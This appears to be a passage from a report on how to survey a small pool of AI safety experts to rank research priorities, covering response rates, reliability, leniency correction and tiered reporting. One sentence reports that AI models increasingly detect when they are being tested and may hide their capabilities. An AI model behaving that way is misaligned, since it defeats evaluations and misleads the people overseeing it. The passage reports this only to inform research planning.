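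In the most recent survey, technical safety research came tenth among 14 sub-fields when respondents chose which most needed significantly more resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that 58 people attending a meeting on existential risk in February 2026 each picked up to three sub-fields, and 15%, or about nine people, picked technical safety research. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. This does not contradict the IAPS ranking, since O'Brien and colleagues left policy and governance off their list. The two surveys overlap only at the level of technical research as a whole.

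Membership is again in dispute. One commenter on the 2026 survey guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject, and another reader replied that several other schools of thought had a claim to be included. In that survey, respondents who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. The IAPS survey asked about experience and employment but not such forecasts, so it is unclear whether people with short timelines dominated some of its categories.

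### What has changed since early 2025

O'Brien and colleagues warned that their results could become outdated quickly. By the time they published in May 2025, new reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 had already led to questions that their list didn't cover. Respondents had also suggested 16 missing research directions.

The areas dropped from the ranking because they had too few ratings include evaluating AI systems' ability to automate AI research, and that omission now looks serious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that by July 2026 AI developers were using AI to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work, and it makes oversight of automated AI development one of its main policy areas. Experts who skipped the subject in early 2025 might well rate it now.

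The Consensus also describes developments that could change the ratings of areas already on the list. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then hide what they can do. That would probably strengthen support for research on finding hidden capabilities, already one of the better-supported areas in sixth place with 16 ratings. Openly released models were an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which adds urgency to research on safeguards that users can't remove. Misuse had also grown enough that the Consensus made societal resilience, previously part of the section on control, a fourth main area of research.

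Other results may have lowered expectations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind report of negative results from sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into understandable parts. The report also covers the team's decision to give them lower priority. Both are directly relevant to the analysis of features and circuits, which respondents had already disagreed about more than almost any other area.

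Tractability ratings can change even if nobody changes their mind about the science. Respondents judged what an additional $10 million would achieve. If funders acted on the results and paid for many more CBRN tests, the next $10 million might achieve less, and a lower rating in a later survey would then reflect the progress already made.

The two editions of the Singapore Consensus can't show which priorities have fallen, because they don't rank subjects and can add new ones without moving others down. A repeat of the IAPS survey could, but at its present size it would detect only large changes. If individual importance ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and an area gets four ratings each time, its average would have to change by about 1.4 points on the five-point scale to exceed two standard errors. With 16 ratings each time, a change of 0.7 would be enough. If only six or seven of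 the old top 15 areas remained in the new top 15, that would not be evidence that opinion had changed, because two surveys in the same month would probably differ by as much.

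## How to rank priorities with a small pool of AI safety experts

Health researchers suggest panels of 45 to 80 scorers, which is a large number for a field as small as AI safety. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff at AI safety organisations, with 620 in technical research and 489 in governance, policy and advocacy. Its author found the organisations through Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had.

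Readers soon disputed some of the figures. One said the Center for Human-Compatible AI had about 18 technical staff instead of 10. Another thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence worked on relevant topics. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. The count also misses people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe the work as safety.

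The largest gap in the September count is probably at the AI companies. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai had searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The September count has 105 people at those companies, and using Glass.ai's figure instead would bring the field to nearly 1,400. Three of the companies said 373 was too low but gave no numbers of their own. Glass.ai's figure also included fellows on temporary contracts and people who report security flaws for a reward.

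The size of the pool depends on how narrowly AI safety work is defined. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, names only a handful of groups working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. One commenter, who also counted research on aligning current systems, estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". A looser definition could include the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, though many are quite junior.

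The table uses the September count and totals each specialty from that count's list of organisations. It shows how many people would reply at a 10% response rate, and the response rate needed for a panel of 45 or 80.

| Pool | People | Replies at 10% | Response needed for 45 | Response needed for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 1,109 | 111 | 4% | 7% |
| Technical research | 620 | 62 | 7% | 13% |
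| Interpretability | 122 | 12 | 37% | 66% |
| Evaluation | 100 | 10 | 45% | 80% |
| Security | 21 | 2 | impossible | impossible |

The specialty figures are rough because each organisation has a single label, so all 40 people listed at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. Still, at the roughly 10% response rate that O'Brien and colleagues got, a survey of the whole technical field could reach 45 scorers, but a survey of one specialty could not.

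### Getting more people to reply

Some organisers recruit far more than 10% of the people they invite. Gillis and colleagues invited 46 senior researchers, 24 accepted, and all 24 completed three rounds. The same response from interpretability researchers would give a panel of about 64. Manyara and colleagues report that 61% to 93% of invited people responded to recent surveys for developing reporting guidelines. However, such rates can overstate participation when they leave out some of the people invited. In one survey they reanalysed, the 92% completion rate for the first round counted only people who had already registered. In another, the completion rate was 66% among those who answered the invitation, but only about 26% among the roughly 1,500 people invited.

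O'Brien and colleagues got fewer respondents than they aimed for and may offer payment next time. A shorter questionnaire might also help. Neither change has been fairly tested in AI safety, but an organiser could easily test payment by offering it to a random half of the people invited.

### When a small pool makes a small panel more accurate

If a panel includes a large share of the pool, few opinions are missing and chance has less effect on the average. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the usual standard error by the finite-population correction,

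√((N − n) / (N − 1)),

where N is the size of the pool and n is the number of respondents. With 25 respondents from a specialty of 40, this is √(15/39), or 0.62. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, the standard error of the average falls from 0.20 to 0.12. It would take 65 respondents from a very large pool to do as well. For 62 respondents out of 620, the correction reduces the error by only 5%.

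The correction is appropriate only when the question is what these 40 people now think, for example because they are choosing a shared agenda. If the 40 stand in for everyone competent to judge the research, including people who will join the specialty next year or who work in a neighbouring one, their average would have a standard error of 0.16 even if all 40 replied. The correction would wrongly reduce that error to zero.

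Most funders should leave the correction out, because they want to know which research is worth funding, and who works in the specialty this year is partly a matter of chance. *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* applies the same reasoning to the society that supplied its scorers.

The correction also assumes that the 25 respondents are a random sample of the 40. If the 15 who didn't reply would have rated an area half a point higher on average than the respondents did, the published average is 0.19 points too low. This bias is larger than the corrected standard error, which doesn't account for it.

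It also doesn't help with opinions that people share because they trained together or have the same employer. In the September count, the 100 people in evaluation all work for three organisations: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). If 25 respondents come from five employers, five from each, and the errors of any two colleagues have a correlation of 0.2, their scores are only as informative about what competent people in general think as those of about 14 independent scorers (25 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.2).

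Rudan lists independence and diversity among the conditions for a useful collective opinion. An anonymous survey stops scorers from copying each other's answers, but colleagues may already have shaped each other's opinions in earlier conversations.

### Spreading a fixed number of ratings

O'Brien and colleagues collected 546 assessments, about ten per respondent. An organiser who expects a similar number can spread them over a long list of priorities or get more assessments per priority by shortening the list. The table uses the Spearman–Brown formula with the single-scorer reliability of 0.16 from the newborn exercise.

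| Items on the list | Ratings per item | Panel reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 105 areas | 5 | 0.50 |
| 50 areas | 11 | 0.68 |
| 20 broad categories | 27 | 0.84 |

The short list of categories looks far better, but a funder who learns that cybersecurity for AI models ranks high still doesn't know which areas within it to fund. In the IAPS survey, two of those areas ranked 9th and 58th.

The 0.84 figure also assumes that broad categories are as easy to tell apart as narrow areas, and they may not be. Good and bad areas within a category partly cancel out, so categories probably differ less from one another than areas do. One scorer may also judge a broad category by its best projects and another by its typical ones. If single-scorer reliability fell to 0.035, the short list would be no more reliable than the long one. Single-scorer reliability could also rise, if people know enough to compare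 whole categories but not every area within them.

The quality of the research a funder chooses matters more to it than the panel's reliability. Under the normal model, the expected shared value of the top-scoring areas, measured from the mean, is what it would be in a perfect ranking multiplied by the square root of panel reliability. In a perfect ranking of 105 areas, the top five would average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. With a panel reliability of 0.50, a funder who picks the five highest-scoring areas can expect an average of 1.4.

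The alternative is to fund the highest-scoring of 20 categories, which also contains about five areas. If half the variation in the areas' value lies between categories, panel reliability falls from 0.84 to 0.72 because categories differ less than individual areas do. The areas in the top category then average only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. The short list of categories does better only if at least about three-quarters of the variation lies between categories. So the long list of areas can be the better guide despite its lower reliability, as long as nobody relies on its exact order.

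This calculation assumes that rating a category is as noisy as rating an area. It also ignores differences in how leniently people rate, which could change the answer because different people usually rate different areas when the list is long.

### Rating in two stages

Another option is to collect a few ratings for every area and use the rest on the areas that score highest. Three ratings for each of the 105 areas would leave 231 of the 546 ratings. If the organisers keep the 21 highest-scoring areas, 11 people could each rate all of them, bringing each of those areas to 14 ratings. Since those 11 people would rate the same list, their leniency would not affect the order in the second stage.

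The first stage can drop good areas. With only three ratings, an area whose true value is two standard deviations above average would miss a shortlist of 21 about a third of the time. Expanding the shortlist to 42 would reduce that to about 12%, but each area on the list would end up with between eight and nine ratings instead of 14.

A long shortlist seems safer, because the second stage can remove a weak area but can't bring back a strong one that has already been cut. Gillis and colleagues kept more than half of each panel's issues. Organisers could also let each specialist keep one area that would otherwise be eliminated. No one seems to have compared one-stage and two-stage research rankings, so this advice depends entirely on the model.

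### Correcting for generous and harsh scorers

If specialists rate only their own areas, a category can rank high because its raters are generous. Having everyone also rate a common set of items makes this visible, because someone who rates those items half a point higher than the rest of the panel is probably generous elsewhere too.

However, a core uses up many of the available ratings. If 53 people each rated five core areas, they would use 265 of the 546 ratings, leaving fewer than three for each of the other 100 areas. If the list had only 40 areas, the other 35 would still get about eight ratings each.

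Five core items also aren't enough to measure one person's leniency well. In the 2014 NeurIPS scores, the variance was 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for noise. Averaging over five items reduces the variance of the noise to 0.25. Subtracting each person's whole apparent leniency would therefore add about as much error as it removed. It's better to subtract a fraction of it,

0.24 / (0.24 + 1.27/c),

where c is the number of core items. The fraction is about a half for five items and two-thirds for ten. Standard statistical software can estimate it from the survey's own data, which is preferable to borrowing figures from a conference.

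The adjustment doesn't remove experts' special enthusiasm for their own field. An interpretability researcher might rate the core like everyone else and still rate every interpretability area a point too high. To detect this, the organisers could ask people in neighbouring fields to rate some of the same areas. A funder would want to know about any gap between insiders and outsiders, although it would not show who was right, since the insiders may know something the others don't.

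### What to publish

Small panels are better at sorting research areas into tiers than at ranking them individually. According to the model, with about five ratings per area, an area that scores in the top third belongs there about two-thirds of the time and belongs in the bottom third only about 6% of the time. With 27 ratings per area, it belongs in the top third about 82% of the time. So an organiser can say with some confidence that the top tier is better than the bottom one, even when two surveys of the same size would share only one or two of their top five areas.

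Areas close to a tier boundary will still fall on the wrong side of it by chance. One solution is to use pairwise comparisons to compute an interval for each area's rank, and put an area in the top tier only if its whole interval lies in the top third. The same rule can define the bottom tier, with the remaining areas placed in an undecided middle. In a small survey most areas may end up undecided, which is awkward to report but useful for a funder to know.

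Rudan and Sheikh suggest bootstrapped confidence intervals for CHNRI scores, but these are unreliable when an area has very few ratings. If three people all give an area a 5, every resample also averages 5, so the interval has zero width even though three ratings are too few to be certain. For an area with so few ratings, organisers should instead assume that ratings vary about as much as they do for other areas.

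Results by subgroup are worth publishing if the groups are large enough. Song and colleagues looked for clusters among their 42 scorers and found none, but with a panel of that size they could easily have missed a small group with different views. Subgroup results could also identify individual experts in a field where people know each other. But because responses were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether experts favoured their own research. Organisers could ask for specialty and employer in broad terms and publish results only for groups of at least five.

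They can also recalculate the ranking without each scorer in turn. If an area has an average of m from n people, leaving out a rating of x changes the average by

(m − x) / (n − 1).

If one expert's rating of an area is two points below the panel's average, leaving it out raises a five-person average by 0.5 and a 25-person average by only 0.08. Organisers could recalculate the ranking with each person left out in turn, then print the best and worst rank that each area reaches. Readers would then see which positions depend on a single rating.

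Leaving out each employer's raters in turn matters more in a field this concentrated. Suppose 12 of an area's 25 raters work at one institute and rate the area 4.6 on average, while the other 13 average 3.8. The published average is 4.2, but it would be 3.8 without the institute's staff. Their ratings may still be right, since they may know the subject best. If staff at several employers share an opinion, leaving out one employer will hardly change the result.

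The best check on a ranking's stability is to split the panel at random and keep the halves apart from the start, as Gillis and colleagues did. The organisers lose almost nothing by doing this, because they can pool the scores afterwards. If 40 scorers all rate the same list and the reliability of a single scorer is 0.16, the two halves' average scores should correlate at about 0.79. If each half also proposes its own ideas, the organisers can see how much the list depends on who was asked.

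Organisers can also split the panel by employer, because a random split puts colleagues in both halves and so hides the effect of a shared employer. For evaluation priorities, for example, they could compare staff of the AI Security Institute with staff of METR and Apollo Research. If those two groups agreed much less than random halves of similar size, the ranking would depend on which employers took part.

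### A few specialists or many generalists

Organisers who can't find 45 specialists could recruit fewer, or fill the places with people who know the field less well. The argument for specialists is that they can judge details that others have to guess at. If this makes them agree more, a few of them can replace many generalists. For example, if single-scorer reliability were 0.30 for specialists and 0.16 for generalists, 20 specialists would be as reliable as 45 generalists.

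There is little sign that specialists agree with each other more than other panelists do. Gillis and colleagues' panels were made up of senior researchers, half of whom had worked in the area for more than 16 years, yet the average correlations between members were only 0.20 and 0.13. The mixed newborn panel had a similar average, about 0.16. Manyara and colleagues found that in one survey, people with at least 15 years' experience in their role gave less replicable results than people with less experience, by at least four percentage points at every panel size. In another survey, they found almost no difference between older and younger participants.

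Experienced people may agree less than generalists without having worse judgement, because each may have learned something different, while the generalists may all have read the same popular summary. The research in which five top performers matched larger groups is little help here, because AI safety has no track records for identifying top performers, and seniority and citations are doubtful substitutes.

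In their review of CHNRI exercises, Rudan and colleagues favour diverse, independent scorers, arguing that such a group makes some kinds of decisions better than the individual experts in it. That is a good reason not to rely on one expert, but it doesn't show whether 15 specialists would rank research priorities better or worse than 60 generalists, which seems not to have been tested.

In the discussion of *PSA*, the commenter who counted a few hundred alignment researchers also thought that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists "predictably" underrate foundational work. If so, adding these generalists to a panel would lower its rank for a bad reason. But people who do foundational work may overrate it, so adding more of them could distort the ranking too. Having both the generalists and the foundational researchers score the same areas would at least show how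 much they disagree.

One sensible compromise is to have specialists rate tractability and a broader panel rate importance. Specialists are better placed to judge whether $10 million would bring progress on a problem in their area. The problem's importance, meaning how much solving it would reduce the risk of severe harm, depends on what else could go wrong and what other research might achieve, and most specialists have no special knowledge of that. This approach is untested, and organisers should publish the two sets of scores separately in case the groups use the scale differently.

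### Which advice has evidence behind it

Gillis and colleagues found that separate panels missed many of each other's issues, which supports splitting a panel and collecting ideas from more than one group. The newborn exercise gives some support for reporting results by subgroup, since scorers in richer and poorer countries shared only eight of their top 20 priorities. The finite-population correction and the leave-one-out checks are arithmetic, so they don't need testing on real panels.

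The advice on list length, shortlists and tiers depends on the model and on a reliability figure from a different field. Real panels may do worse than the model predicts, as the NeurIPS committees did. IAPS could improve on that figure by estimating single-scorer reliability and leniency from the 546 assessments it already has, though the estimates would be rough because many respondents rated only a few areas. If single-scorer reliability turned out to be 0.30, five ratings per area would give a panel reliability of about 0.68 instead of 0.50, and the case for shortening the list would be much weaker.
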